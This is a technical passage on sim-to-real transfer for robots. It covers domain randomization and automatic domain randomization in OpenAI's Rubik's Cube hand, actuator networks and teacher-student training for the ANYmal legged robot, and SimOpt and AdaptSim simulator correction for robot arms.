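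### Widening the ranges automatically

Choosing the ranges for the block by hand took months of trial and error on the robot. For the cube, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, developed automatic domain randomization (ADR), which sets the ranges during training. Each parameter starts at a single value with no variation, based on measurements of the real system, and has a lower and an upper limit that move separately. In about half of the simulated attempts, the program draws every parameter from its current range as usual. The other attempts also test the limits:

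1. The program picks one parameter and one of its two limits at random. It sets the parameter to exactly that limit and draws the others from their ranges.
2. It runs the policy and records the number of successes.
3. After 240 results for the same limit, it takes their average. If the average is at least 20, it moves the limit outwards by a small step. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the limit inwards. Otherwise the limit stays where it is, and in all three cases the count starts again.

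The width of the cube is one such parameter. The simulator sets it to 5.7 × e^(0.15λ) centimetres, and ADR changes the limits of λ in steps of 0.02. With invented test results, three updates of the upper limit might go as follows:

| Update | Average successes at the upper limit | New upper limit of λ | Largest cube in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | 0 | 5.700 cm |
| 1 | 26 | 0.02 | 5.717 cm |
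| 2 | 21 | 0.04 | 5.734 cm |
| 3 | 9 | 0.02 | 5.717 cm |

After the third update, the policy trains on the narrower range until it can handle the larger cube. By the end of OpenAI's training, the cubes ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, a net change of about 50 steps in each direction.

Gravity in the simulation ended up ranging from 6 to 14 m/s². The team wanted more variety than their uncertainty about the real world required. They argued that a network of limited size cannot memorize a separate solution for every simulated world, so with enough variety it has to learn to adapt during the attempt.

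ADR can vary only the effects that the simulator has parameters for. To imitate other effects, the team disturbed the joints and the cube with the outputs of small, untrained networks, giving them new random weights for each attempt. In tests between simulators, this worked better than networks trained specifically to disrupt the policy. Akkaya and colleagues suspect this is because the random networks' disturbances were more varied.

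"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" compared ADR with the old manually chosen ranges on the block task, training a policy with each for just under 14 days on the same computers. In simulation, the policy trained on the manual ranges averaged 42.5 successes and the ADR policy averaged 40.5, but the test used the manual ranges, which favoured the policy trained on them. On the real hand, the ADR policy averaged 13.3 successes and the other policy averaged 2.7. A longer ADR run on more computers reached an average of 32 and a median of 42 on the real hand.

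### What the hand did with the cube

A conventional program, Kociemba's solver, computed the moves that would solve the puzzle, and the network had to find the finger movements to carry them out. The network received the moves one at a time. Each was either a 90-degree turn of the top face or a flip of the whole cube to put another face on top.

In most trials, the cube also contained sensors. The team had rebuilt a commercial Bluetooth cube to measure the angle of each face to within about 5 degrees, while three cameras tracked the whole cube's position and orientation. In the remaining trials, the team used the cameras to measure the face angles too, and cut a corner from each centre sticker to make the rotations visible. Motion capture tracked the fingertips in all trials.

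The vision network needed randomization to work on real images. Without it, the average error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees on real images, about as bad as guessing at random. Randomization raised the error in simulation to 6.5 degrees but cut the error on real images to 7.8 degrees.

A real cube has springs, slightly flexible pieces and faces that jam when misaligned. The simulated one had 26 rigid pieces that could overlap slightly, and the team matched its physics only roughly to a real cube. They modeled the hand more carefully. When they sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, the fingers moved differently, so they added simulated tendons and pulleys and refitted the joint parameters. Even with extensive randomization, the corrected simulator raised the real hand's average number of rotations from 4.8 to 14.3 on a simplified cube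 with two turning faces.

The policy trained for several months on 64 GPUs and more than 29,000 processor cores and accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. This total includes periods when the team was still changing the simulator and the network.

For the main test, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which takes the same finger skills as solving it and is easier to set up. The full sequence had 26 face turns and 17 flips. Completing half of it took 22 successful moves, which the team equates to solving a cube that needs 15 face turns. Each policy had ten trials with the same sequence.

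| Policy | Source of face angles | Average successful moves | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-chosen ranges, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, months | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The success rates in OpenAI's announcement, 60% and 20%, are for the cube with sensors. With cameras alone, the hand completed half the sequence twice and never finished it. The samples are also small, and two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 56%. However, no cube needs more than 26 face turns, and almost all need fewer.

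The hand also kept making some progress when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together or prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. They did not measure how much these disturbances reduced its success rate.

### Caution and computing cost

The main objection to wide randomization is that it produces cautious policies and uses a lot of computation. A policy that must handle both slippery and sticky blocks may grip harder and move more slowly than any one block requires.

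With randomization, learning to turn the block took about 100 years of simulated experience, or 50 hours of actual training, compared with about 3 years, or 1.5 hours, without it. Akkaya and colleagues also found that when they kept the ranges fixed, wider ranges took longer to learn. They suspect that a hard enough task would become impossible to learn this way, because an untrained policy would almost never earn a reward. ADR reduces the problem by starting with one simulated world. In their test, training with ADR was much faster than training with any of the fixed ranges, but the cube still took months.

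Training for some tasks now uses less computation. *DexSim2Real* (2026) gives each method it compares 48 GPU-hours, and one of its tasks is turning a cube by 90 degrees in a real four-fingered hand. OpenAI's block policy used eight GPUs for 50 hours, or 400 GPU-hours, as well as 6,144 processor cores. The comparison is rough because the tasks and chips differ.

There is less evidence that randomization made OpenAI's hand too cautious. On the real block task, the policy with hand-chosen ranges took about 32 seconds per success, compared with 4.5 for ADR after the same training time. The two longer ADR runs, with wider ranges, took 5.1 and 5.2 seconds. The slight slowdown may come from caution, but each policy had only ten trials, and the times also reflect how often the hand got stuck. Measuring caution alone would require a policy trained in a perfectly accurate simulator of the same hand,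 which nobody has.

Memory should also let the policy act less cautiously once it has inferred the physics of its environment. In simulated tests with the cube, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took around 4 seconds. Awkward starting positions caused part of the delay. But when the team erased the policy's memory mid-run, the flips slowed down and then sped up again, although the physics had not changed. Memory does not help with the first few moves, when the real hand was also more likely to drop the cube.

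Randomization cannot prepare a policy for something the simulator leaves out entirely. The real block sometimes caught an edge in a screw hole that the simulated hand did not have. The team also tried a ball, which the hand could turn only a few times in a row, possibly because they had not varied how objects roll in simulation.

Small errors can remain even when the relevant effects are in the simulator. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, describes a "last centimeter gap" in tasks that involve contact, and addresses it with softer hardware. A policy trained with domain randomization had to lift objects from a table that was 6 millimetres too high. It succeeded in 36.7% of trials with a rigid gripper and 63.3% with a flexible one. Other researchers have adjusted the randomization ranges after real trials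 or used language models to choose them.

### In-hand manipulation since the cube

Later systems needed less special equipment. OpenAI's hand worked inside a cage of cameras, whereas *DeXtreme* (2022) describes a similar object-turning task in an open laboratory. The targets in *DeXtreme* could be any orientation, while OpenAI's always had one face of the block pointing upwards. In *Visual Dexterity*, Chen, Tippur and colleagues (2022) used a single depth camera to turn objects whose shapes had not appeared in training. The median turn took about seven seconds, and their hand could also work facing downwards, holding the object up while turning it.

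Robot hands were still unreliable in 2026. *DEXTERA* (2026) tests three policies that learn from examples, using two real robot hands mounted on arms. The tasks involve a lot of contact but do not focus specifically on turning objects within the hand, so the results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. With only simulated training data, the policies succeeded in 35.0%, 15.8% and 36.7% of real trials. Adding a limited number of real demonstrations raised these rates to 62.5%, 55.8% and 67.5%. Average success in simulation rose only from 62.4% to 67.3%, so the average gap between simulated and real success shrank from about 33 percentage points to 5.

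Some of the difficulty exists even in simulation. *Dex-X* (2026) trains simulated hands from videos of people and lets them sense the force at each fingertip. It reports a 64.8% success rate in simulation at moving an object within the hand, compared with 11.5% for a method based on imitation.

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) calls transfer for in-hand manipulation "not fully addressed" and attributes the slow progress to touch sensors and inaccurate models of motors. Its method, inspired by work on legged robots, simulates touch, measures how the current in each motor relates to its torque, and varies the motor model during training. The resulting policies ran on a real five-fingered hand without further training.

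## The four-legged robot ANYmal: modelling motors and training with hidden information

OpenAI handled most of the errors in its simulated hand by varying the simulator's settings during training. A group at ETH Zurich instead measured ANYmal's real motors and trained a neural network to imitate them in the simulator. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) used this method to make the robot walk, run and get up after falling, all on a laboratory floor. Within three years, the group had a policy that enabled ANYmal to hike up a mountain.

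### Why walking exposes errors in simulated motors

Each step of a walking robot ends in a small collision with the ground. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, put the vertical force on a running four-legged robot at up to three times its body weight. The motors have to respond at once because a legged robot, unlike an arm on a fixed base, may already be tipping over by the time a late torque arrives.

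The ANYmal of 2019 weighed about 32 kilograms and had twelve joints, three per leg. Each joint contains an electric motor, a gearbox and a spring. The spring protects the joint from impacts and lets the robot measure torque, but it also makes the motor harder to simulate. A command from the policy passes through four stages:

1. A controller compares the target angle with the actual angle and computes a torque.
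2. A second controller computes the motor current needed for that torque.
3. The electronics convert this current into voltages.
4. The motor turns the gears, the gears wind up the spring, and the spring turns the joint.

These stages add delays, and engineers cannot observe everything that happens between them. The motor in this robot was also limited to about 40 newton-metres (Nm) of torque and 12 radians per second.

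An idealized motor model includes only the first stage. It assumes that the joint instantly receives the torque

τ = k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed

Hwangbo and colleagues set k_p to 50 Nm per radian and k_d to 0.1. A stationary joint that is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from its target therefore gets 10 Nm of torque immediately.

Hwangbo and colleagues trained a policy with this idealized model and ran it on the real robot. The robot's limbs shook violently, and it fell before completing a single step. They also tried a detailed model that combined the motor's own control software with measured physical parameters. After more than a week of tuning, the policy trained with that model fell in the same way. They think the modelled delays were wrong, because the response time of a spring-driven joint depends on the size of the movement.

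### Training a network to imitate the motors

To collect data, the team ran a simple program that moved ANYmal's feet up and down in sine waves so that they repeatedly touched the ground. They varied the height of the movement from 5 to 10 centimetres and its frequency from 1 to 25 cycles per second, and pushed the robot by hand. All twelve joints use identical drives, so recording them together 400 times a second gave more than a million samples in under four minutes. The wide range of frequencies was necessary because a network trained without it made the simulated legs oscillate unnaturally.

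The actuator network has six inputs for each joint. Three are the differences between the joint's target and actual angles now, 0.01 seconds ago and 0.02 seconds ago, and the other three are the joint's speeds at those times. The network outputs the torque at the joint.

The earlier readings help because the current ones do not determine the torque. Suppose a joint is stationary and 0.2 radians from its target. If the target has only just moved, the spring is still slack and the torque is small. If something has been blocking the joint for a while, the spring has wound up and the torque is large. The current angle and speed are the same in both cases, but 0.01 seconds earlier the joint's distance from its target was different.

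The team compared the network's predictions with measured torques, first on data withheld from its training and then on recordings of trained policies moving the real robot:

| Recording | Average error, idealized motor | Average error, actuator network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withheld sine-wave data | 3.55 Nm | 0.74 Nm |
| Trained policies | 5.74 Nm | 0.97 Nm |

The network was less accurate on the trained policies, which moved differently from the sine-wave program, but its error was still only about a sixth of the idealized motor's.

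In the simulator, the policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and the actuator network converts these targets and recent joint readings into twelve torques. The physics engine then computes how the body moves, which gives the next joint readings. According to NVIDIA's *Actuator Modeling*, the actuator network's weights stay fixed during reinforcement learning, so only the policy changes.

Hwangbo and colleagues kept conventional equations for the rest of the body, because rigid links on good bearings behave much as the equations predict. They were less sure of the masses, so they trained on 30 versions of the robot with link masses varied by up to 15%. The simulation ran about a thousand times faster than real time on an ordinary desktop computer. Training a walking policy took four hours and covered nine days of simulated time.

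### Speed, accuracy and getting up

The team compared the walking policy with the best existing controller for ANYmal, which engineers had designed by hand. In a 30-second test, the robot received a new random command for speed and direction every two seconds.

| Measurement | Trained policy | Earlier controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error in speed | 0.143 m/s | 0.231 m/s |
| Average error in turning rate | 0.174 rad/s | 0.278 rad/s |
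| Average torque | 8.23 Nm | 11.7 Nm |
| Average mechanical power | 78.1 W | 97.3 W |

A second policy, trained for speed, reached 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 on the real robot, a gap of about 5%. The robot's previous record was 1.2 metres per second.

For a third policy, the team dropped simulated robots from a height of one metre in random positions and trained them to get up. The policy worked on the first attempt on hardware. They then loosened a limit on joint speed, which raised the success rate to 100%. The robot got up from all nine starting positions they tried, including one that was almost upside down. They had these results by the second day of physical experiments, so the outer loop needed very few rounds.

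Two policy networks that differed only in their activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, could perform similarly in simulation but very differently on the robot. Hwangbo and colleagues suggest that some activation functions allow extremely large commands when the robot enters a situation it never encountered in training.

The policies kept working for more than three months as the robot wore down, even after the team installed a drive with a spring three times stiffer. The simulated motor evidently did not have to match the real one exactly, although one that responded instantly was too inaccurate.

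### A teacher with information the robot lacks

These policies walked only on flat ground. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) wanted a policy for rough terrain that used no cameras or laser scanners, because snow, water and thick vegetation interfere with them. The robot would have only its joint sensors and an inertial sensor in its body, so it would have to detect a step by hitting it.

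Training such a policy directly with reinforcement learning did not even teach the simulated robot to balance. The robot had to work out the shape of the ground from its joint readings while learning to walk on it, with very little reward to learn from.

Lee and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. They first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher policy with privileged information, which is available in the simulator but which a real robot cannot measure. This included the exact ground height at nine points around each foot, the friction, the contact forces and any external push. One part of the teacher network compresses this information into a short list of numbers, l̄. The rest combines l̄ with ordinary sensor readings to produce an action, ā.

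The student policy receives only the ordinary readings, but it gets a history of them covering the last two seconds. From these it produces its own list l and action a, and training minimizes

L = ‖ā − a‖² + ‖l̄ − l‖²

The first term trains the student to copy the teacher's actions, and the second trains it to reconstruct the teacher's summary of the terrain. When a foot hits a stair, for example, the teacher has the stair's height as an input. The student has only a record of a leg that stopped short of its target, and it learns to convert that record into numbers close to the teacher's summary. OpenAI's hand policy also used memory to infer physical properties, but it learned only from the reward, while the teacher gives the student a correct answer at every time step.

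The student controls the simulated robot during this stage, and the program computes the action the teacher would take in each situation. If the teacher were in control, the student's training data would include few of the awkward positions its own mistakes lead to.

In simulated tests, a policy trained without a teacher could not walk up a slope or cross a step. Students with a shorter memory did nearly as well on slopes but worse on steps, especially with their hind legs. Under a steady sideways push, a student with a two-second memory drifted 35.5% less than one that used a single reading.

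On the real robot, the student showed a reflex that nobody had programmed. When the robot's left front foot caught on a step 16.8 centimetres high, it lifted that foot up to 22.5 centimetres on the next swing, compared with 12.9 centimetres on flat ground.

Imitating the teacher does not give the student information that its own sensors never pick up. The teacher can avoid a drop because the simulator gives it the height of the ground. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their blind robot would walk off a cliff if someone commanded it to.

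### Terrain that gets harder

If the simulator picks terrain at random, a policy early in training falls almost immediately on most of it and learns little. Lee and colleagues used a terrain curriculum, which adjusts the difficulty as the policy improves. They define a terrain's traversability as the share of time steps in which the robot moves in the commanded direction faster than 0.2 metres per second. The curriculum favours terrains with traversability between 50% and 90%.

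With invented numbers for steps of three heights, it might work like this:

| Step height | Traversability early in training | Traversability later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 cm | 80% (use) | 98% (too easy) |
| 12 cm | 30% (too hard) | 75% (use) |
| 20 cm | 5% (too hard) | 40% (too hard) |

The program keeps a set of terrains, each described by a few numbers such as step height and width. At regular intervals, it copies the terrains in the useful range, drops most of the others and changes some of the numbers slightly at random. This is a particle filter, and it works much like the evolutionary searches of the 1990s, but with terrains instead of controllers. The program also brings back older terrains so that the policy does not lose skills it has learned. Teachers trained on a fixed random mix of terrains had much lower success rates.

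### Mud, tunnels and a mountain

The simulated ground was always rigid and consisted of hills, steps and stairs, but the real robot crossed mud, snow, rubble, running water and thick vegetation without further training. This may be because a foot sinking into mud produces joint readings similar to those of a foot stepping into a hollow, which the student had encountered in training. On moss, the robot averaged 0.45 metres per second, compared with 0.20 with an earlier hand-designed controller. It slowed to 0.25 in vegetation, which the earlier controller could not get through.

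The policy also ran in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest held by a US defence research agency in which robots explore tunnels, caves and underground buildings. In the urban round, two ANYmals completed four 60-minute missions without the walking policy failing. One went down a staircase with a slope of about 45 degrees.

A robot that senses the ground only by touch is slow. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) added a map of ground heights, built from a laser scanner or depth cameras, in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*. Such maps are often wrong. A shiny floor can appear as a trench, tall grass as a solid surface, and an overhanging branch as a tall obstacle.

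The student received a deliberately damaged version of the teacher's perfect map. In 60% of simulated attempts, the damage was ordinary measurement noise. In 30%, large parts of the map were at the wrong height, and in 10% the noise was so strong that the map was useless. The student network contains a gate, which multiplies the information from the map by learned factors between 0 and 1 before it reaches the part of the network that chooses actions. When the joint readings conflict with the map, the student can match the teacher better by lowering these factors.

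The researchers tested this with a foam block that looked solid. The robot prepared to step onto it, but its foot sank, and the network's estimate of the ground height dropped to the correct value. When they covered the sensors completely, the robot bumped into the first stair, lifted its feet higher and climbed the rest.

With the map, ANYmal reliably climbed single steps up to 30.5 centimetres high, while the blind policy began to fail at 20 centimetres. The robot's top speed on flat ground doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 metres per second.

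The longest single test was a 2.2-kilometre loop on the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland, with 120 metres of ascent, wet rock and tree roots. ANYmal finished in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner's estimate for people. It did not fall, but the team stopped it to reattach a shoe and change batteries. In the final of the Subterranean Challenge, four ANYmals using this policy covered more than 1,700 metres without a fall, and their team won.

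These two outings add up to about 3.9 kilometres. If falls happened at random, covering that distance without a fall would still be consistent with an average of one fall every 1.3 kilometres. That rate would be good for a research robot but might not be enough for one that works alone.

The policy did not transfer well at first. The simulator stored the terrain as a grid of heights, which cannot represent a vertical surface, so the front of each stair sloped slightly. The policy learned to use these slopes, which real stairs do not have, so Miki and colleagues rebuilt the simulated stairs from boxes.

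### Thousands of robots on one graphics processor

According to Rudin and colleagues, Lee's policy took 12 hours to train and Miki's took 120. Rudin's team trained theirs in twenty minutes with the help of Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator that runs both the simulation and the network updates on the graphics processor. Earlier systems usually simulated the robots on the main processor and updated the network on a graphics processor, and moving data between the two could take up to 50 times longer than the graphics processor's own calculations.

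The policy used on the real robot was trained with 4,096 simulated ANYmals. Each contributed 24 time steps, or about half a second of experience, to an update. If the total number of steps per update is fixed, adding robots leaves fewer steps for each. The policy got much worse when each robot had too few steps for the algorithm to connect actions with their results.

They also simplified the terrain curriculum. A robot moves up a level after each successful crossing and moves down if it covers less than half the distance its commanded speed requires. Robots that complete the top level return to a random one. The robots' positions on the map show training progress. A third of the way through one run, the robots had mastered slopes and walking down stairs but were still learning to climb.

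An engineer who corrects a bad reward waits five days for a new policy if training takes 120 hours, but can try several corrections in a morning if it takes twenty minutes. Rudin and colleagues suggest that people could also train a policy for a particular place from a scan of it. Frey and colleagues credit simulators of this kind with bringing large-scale training to consumer hardware.

However, the quickly trained policy was not as good as Miki's. The real height map was worse than the simulated one, and the robot became unreliable at high speed, so the team limited it to 0.6 metres per second. They had not used teacher-student training, but planned to combine it with their own method.

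### Motor models since 2019

Robot makers have made the motors themselves easier to predict. Frey and colleagues write that many newer legged robots use wide, flat motors with low gear ratios, whose torque is nearly proportional to the current. A simple formula can model these motors much more accurately than it could model ANYmal's.

A small set of measured parameters may be enough for ANYmal. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) replaced the actuator network with 49 numbers: four for each of the twelve joints (inertia, damping, friction and angle offset) and one delay shared by all joints. To find these values, engineers hang the robot in the air, swing its legs at gradually increasing frequencies for 20 to 60 seconds, and record the joint angles. They then replay the same commands on 4,096 simulated robots with different parameters, and an evolutionary algorithm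 searches for the set that best reproduces the recording. This form of system identification takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics processor and does not require torque sensors.

The fitted delay for ANYmal was 7.5 milliseconds, long enough for a joint on the current model to turn almost 4 degrees at top speed. On another robot, the fitted inertia of one joint was about four times what would be expected from the motor's parts, so testing motors separately on a bench can be misleading.

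The real robots walked using the resulting policies. Training varied the ground friction and pushed the robots, but did not randomize the robots' own physical parameters. On a running track, ANYmal used 32% less energy per metre than with the group's earlier policy, which was trained with an actuator network, so it could go about 47% farther on the same battery. The new training also penalized energy use more accurately, so the motor model may account for only part of the saving.

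Neural networks also have trouble with movements outside their training data. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026), a new actuator model predicted torques more accurately than three kinds of neural network in all five walking trials. Hwangbo and colleagues had warned that their method might not suit hydraulic robots, because joints that share a supply of pressurized fluid affect one another.

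The standard ways of narrowing the reality gap may all fall short for fast movements. The project page for *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* compares several on a robot that throws a ball. Fitting the physical parameters produced a successful but jittery throw. With domain randomization, the real movement differed substantially from the simulated one. An actuator network based on motor current also left a gap. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes the team's alternative, a different kind of actuator network that captures the friction and lag in the gears.

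Actuator networks have spread slowly beyond four-legged robots, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026), although one group has used them for an excavator's hydraulics.

### Terrain and failures that remain difficult

Miki's policy treated hidden ground as continuing at the same level, so the robot might step off an edge. The robot also could not free a leg from a narrow hole or climb a high ledge. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) later addressed part of this by marking hidden areas of the map as uncertain instead of filling them in. With this system, ANYmal crossed stepping stones 19 centimetres wide with height differences of 20 centimetres, an arrangement that was not in its training. When a misstep tilted some loose blocks, it recovered using its knees.

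Stairs still cause failures in some recent systems. *Learning Perceptive Platform Adaptive Locomotion Controllers for Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) tests policies designed to work on robots with different bodies. All the policies walked reliably on flat ground, but on the real ANYmal they did worse on stairs and large vertical obstacles. With one policy, the robot sagged even on flat ground, and the team did not test that policy with extra weight for fear of damaging the robot.

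Policies also continue to exploit simulator errors. *LoComposition* (2026) describes a policy that appeared to master fairly difficult terrain in simulation by exploiting inaccurate physics and exceeding the real hardware's limits. Adding those limits as training constraints reduced the violations by more than 99%. The constrained policy then crossed several kinds of obstacle on a real Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, without further training.

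Operators already use ANYmal to inspect offshore oil and gas facilities. According to Frey and colleagues, simulators still cannot reproduce some situations well, including plants that tangle around the feet, ground that gives way and cluttered surroundings. ANYmal has walked through mud and vegetation, but its engineers could not use the simulator to measure how often it would fail there. Engineers also cannot yet prove that a walking policy is safe, partly because a robot with incomplete information about the ground cannot always tell which positions are safe.

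## Robot arms whose simulator was corrected after each round of real trials

The engineers who trained ANYmal could measure its motors in advance because the robot always has the same twelve joints. A robot arm also has to handle objects, and it is often unclear which of an object's properties matter until a policy has failed. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) therefore corrected their simulator after each round of real trials, using a method called SimOpt that automates part of the outer loop. They used it to teach one arm to swing a peg on a rope into a hole and another to open a drawer.

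### How SimOpt corrects the simulator

The engineers start with a rough guess for each unknown parameter, such as the friction of the drawer handle. Each guess is a bell curve with a mean and a spread. A round of SimOpt then goes as follows:

1. Train a policy in simulated worlds drawn from these bell curves, as in ordinary domain randomization.
2. Run the policy three times on the real arm, and record the joint angles and the position of the peg or drawer handle.
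3. Run the same policy in 9,600 simulated worlds with different parameters, and compare each simulated recording with the real ones.
4. Shift the bell curves towards the parameters that gave the closest match. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times with the same real recordings.
5. Train again in the corrected simulator.

Step 4 looks for the distribution that minimizes the average mismatch:

E_{ξ∼p_φ}[ D(τ_ξ, τ_real) ]

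Here ξ is one set of parameters, p_φ is the distribution it is drawn from, τ_ξ and τ_real are the simulated and real recordings, and D adds up the differences between them over time. In the peg task, D weights errors in the peg's position much more heavily than errors in the joint angles. The simulator computes the reward during training, so nobody has to measure how well the real arm did.

Each shift must also satisfy a limit:

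D_KL(p_new ‖ p_old) ≤ ε

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For a single bell curve whose standard deviation σ stays fixed, it equals (change in mean)² / (2σ²). In the peg task, the limit ε was 1, which would let the mean move by at most √2 ≈ 1.4 standard deviations. If a friction coefficient had a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, one update could raise the mean to at most 0.44. When several parameters change together, the limit applies to their combined change.

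The limit exists because the recordings come from a policy trained under the old distribution. That policy might behave erratically in a very different simulation, and comparing its simulated movements with the real ones would then reveal little about the true parameters.

### A peg on a rope and a drawer

In the peg task, the peg hangs from the robot's hand on a soft rope, and the hole is tilted at 45 degrees. The first policy missed the hole. After one correction, the policy got the peg much closer, but the peg has to enter at a slight angle, which is hard to arrange with a rope. The policy trained after the second correction could insert the peg.

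In the drawer task, the first policy reached the handle and began to pull, but it let the gripper tilt, so one finger pushed against the handle from below and forced the gripper open. One correction to the simulator fixed this.

| | Peg on a rope | Drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot arm | ABB Yumi | Franka Panda |
| Training time per round | About 7 minutes | About 22 minutes |
| Corrections to the simulator | 2 | 1 |
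| Real runs used for corrections | 6 | 3 |
| Result before correction | Missed the hole | Lost its grip on the handle |
| Successes after correction | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Training was this fast because the team had 64 GPUs. They do not give success rates for the uncorrected policies. Twenty successes in a row are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Even so, the team used very few real runs, only nine for two tasks.

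OpenAI dealt with uncertainty about its robot hand by randomizing the simulator's settings over wider ranges, but Chebotar and colleagues found that wide ranges could stop their arm from learning. In a simulated test, they varied the sideways position of a cabinet. With a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the policy learned to open the drawer, but with 10 centimetres it learned only to reach the handle. In the peg task, wide ranges produced pegs too big for the hole and ropes too short to reach it.

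SimOpt can start from a narrow range of simulator parameters and move it. The policy opened the drawer after three rounds when the cabinet was shifted by 15 centimetres, and after five when it was shifted by 22 centimetres. These tests used a small network and short training runs, so a larger system might have coped with the wide ranges. OpenAI's automatic method also avoids part of the problem by starting with a narrow range.

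### Why a good match can still mislead

SimOpt is a form of system identification and shares its two weaknesses. One is that different sets of parameters can fit the same recordings. Suppose an arm pulls a drawer with 10 newtons of force, and the drawer accelerates at 2 m/s². The drawer could weigh 4 kilograms and have 2 newtons of friction, since (10 − 2)/4 = 2, or weigh 3 kilograms and have 4 newtons of friction, since (10 − 4)/3 = 2. More recordings at 10 newtons would not show which drawer is the real one. At 20 newtons, the heavier drawer would accelerate at 4.5 m/s² and the lighter one at 5.3, so if a policy learned to pull that hard on the wrong simulated drawer, the real drawer's acceleration would differ from the simulated one by almost a fifth.

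Repeated rounds help with this, because each new policy moves differently and its recordings can rule out some of the remaining candidates. But some ambiguity may remain. Chebotar and colleagues found that the simulated joints' compliance (how easily they give way) and damping partly offset each other, so an error in one could hide an error in the other. The fit may also be uninformative about a parameter. The rope's mean density went from 2,500 to 2,500.12, but its standard deviation had started below 3, so the search never tried values far from the first guess.

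The other weakness is that changing a simulator's settings cannot fix a model that leaves something out. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *AdaptSim*, had an arm push two bottles of the same size but different weights so that they slid across a table. In their simulator, the distance a bottle slides depends on its speed and the friction but not on its weight. The real bottles consistently travelled different distances, and the heavy one also turned slightly because its base was uneven. A friction coefficient fitted to these slides has to compensate for errors that friction did not cause. Engineers can add a residual model to correct what the equations miss, as the builders of a racing drone later did, or stop trying to match the real motion.

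### Tuning the simulator for success

Ren and colleagues chose to stop matching. They call the part of the reality gap that no parameter setting can remove the "irreducible gap", and they judge a setting by how well the resulting policy performs on the real robot. If π_φ is the policy that comes out of training under distribution p_φ, AdaptSim looks for the φ that maximizes

J_real(π_φ)

Trying out many values of φ on the real robot would be slow. An earlier method of this kind needed 150 real runs. AdaptSim does most of the searching in simulation, by practising on stand-ins for the real world:

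1. The program picks hidden parameters for a simulated world that plays the part of reality.
2. It trains a task policy with some other set of parameters and runs it in the stand-in world.
3. A second network, the adaptation policy, receives the current parameters and a recording of the attempt. For each parameter, it chooses a fixed step up, a fixed step down or no change.
4. The program trains the task policy with the new parameters. Its score in the stand-in world is the adaptation policy's reward.

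After training on many stand-in worlds, the adaptation policy has learned which changes tend to help after each kind of failure. The engineers then replace the stand-in with the real robot and repeat steps 2 to 4 for a few rounds, without training the adaptation policy any further.

A simulated test shows that the simulator that most closely matches recorded motion is not always the best one. Ren and colleagues compared AdaptSim with BayesSim, which, like SimOpt, tries to match recorded motion. The task was to swing up a pendulum with two joints in four worlds whose true parameters lay outside the range the methods could choose from. A score of 0 equals ordinary domain randomization, and 1 is the best that any available setting could achieve.

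| World | Mismatch in motion, BayesSim | Mismatch in motion, AdaptSim | Score, BayesSim | Score, AdaptSim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.1 | 17.6 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 21.7 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 16.4 | 39.9 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 56.4 | 75.8 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

BayesSim matched the motion better in every world and scored worse in every world, although the difference in the fourth is tiny.

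The same thing happened on a real arm that had to scoop food off a table with a spatula. For thin slices of toy cucumber, BayesSim correctly chose a cylinder as the simulated shape, but the resulting policy never scooped one up. AdaptSim chose an ellipsoid, which does not resemble a cucumber slice, and its policy succeeded 60% of the time. That policy had learned to keep the spatula on the table longer before lifting, which stopped the slice from slipping off. Each scooping result comes from only five trials.

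When pushing the heavy bottle, AdaptSim needed 16 real trials to reach a score of about 0.83, while learning directly from real pushes took 40. AdaptSim helps less when the simulator is nearly right. In simulated pushing tests with parameters inside the available range, BayesSim scored 0.98 and AdaptSim 0.95. AdaptSim also did no better than the other methods at scooping Brussels sprouts, which probably behaved unlike anything in its simulations. Ren and colleagues tuned the simulator for one task at a time, and a simulator that represents cucumber as an ellipsoid because this helps with scooping may be unsuitable for learning to slice.

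### Practising from the point of failure

A third option is to correct the training data instead of the simulated physics. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *GSWorld* for policies that imitate demonstrations and take camera images as input. They photographed the real robot, table and objects from many angles and rebuilt them with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs. An ordinary physics engine computes how the objects move, and the blobs move with them, so the simulated camera images look almost like photographs.

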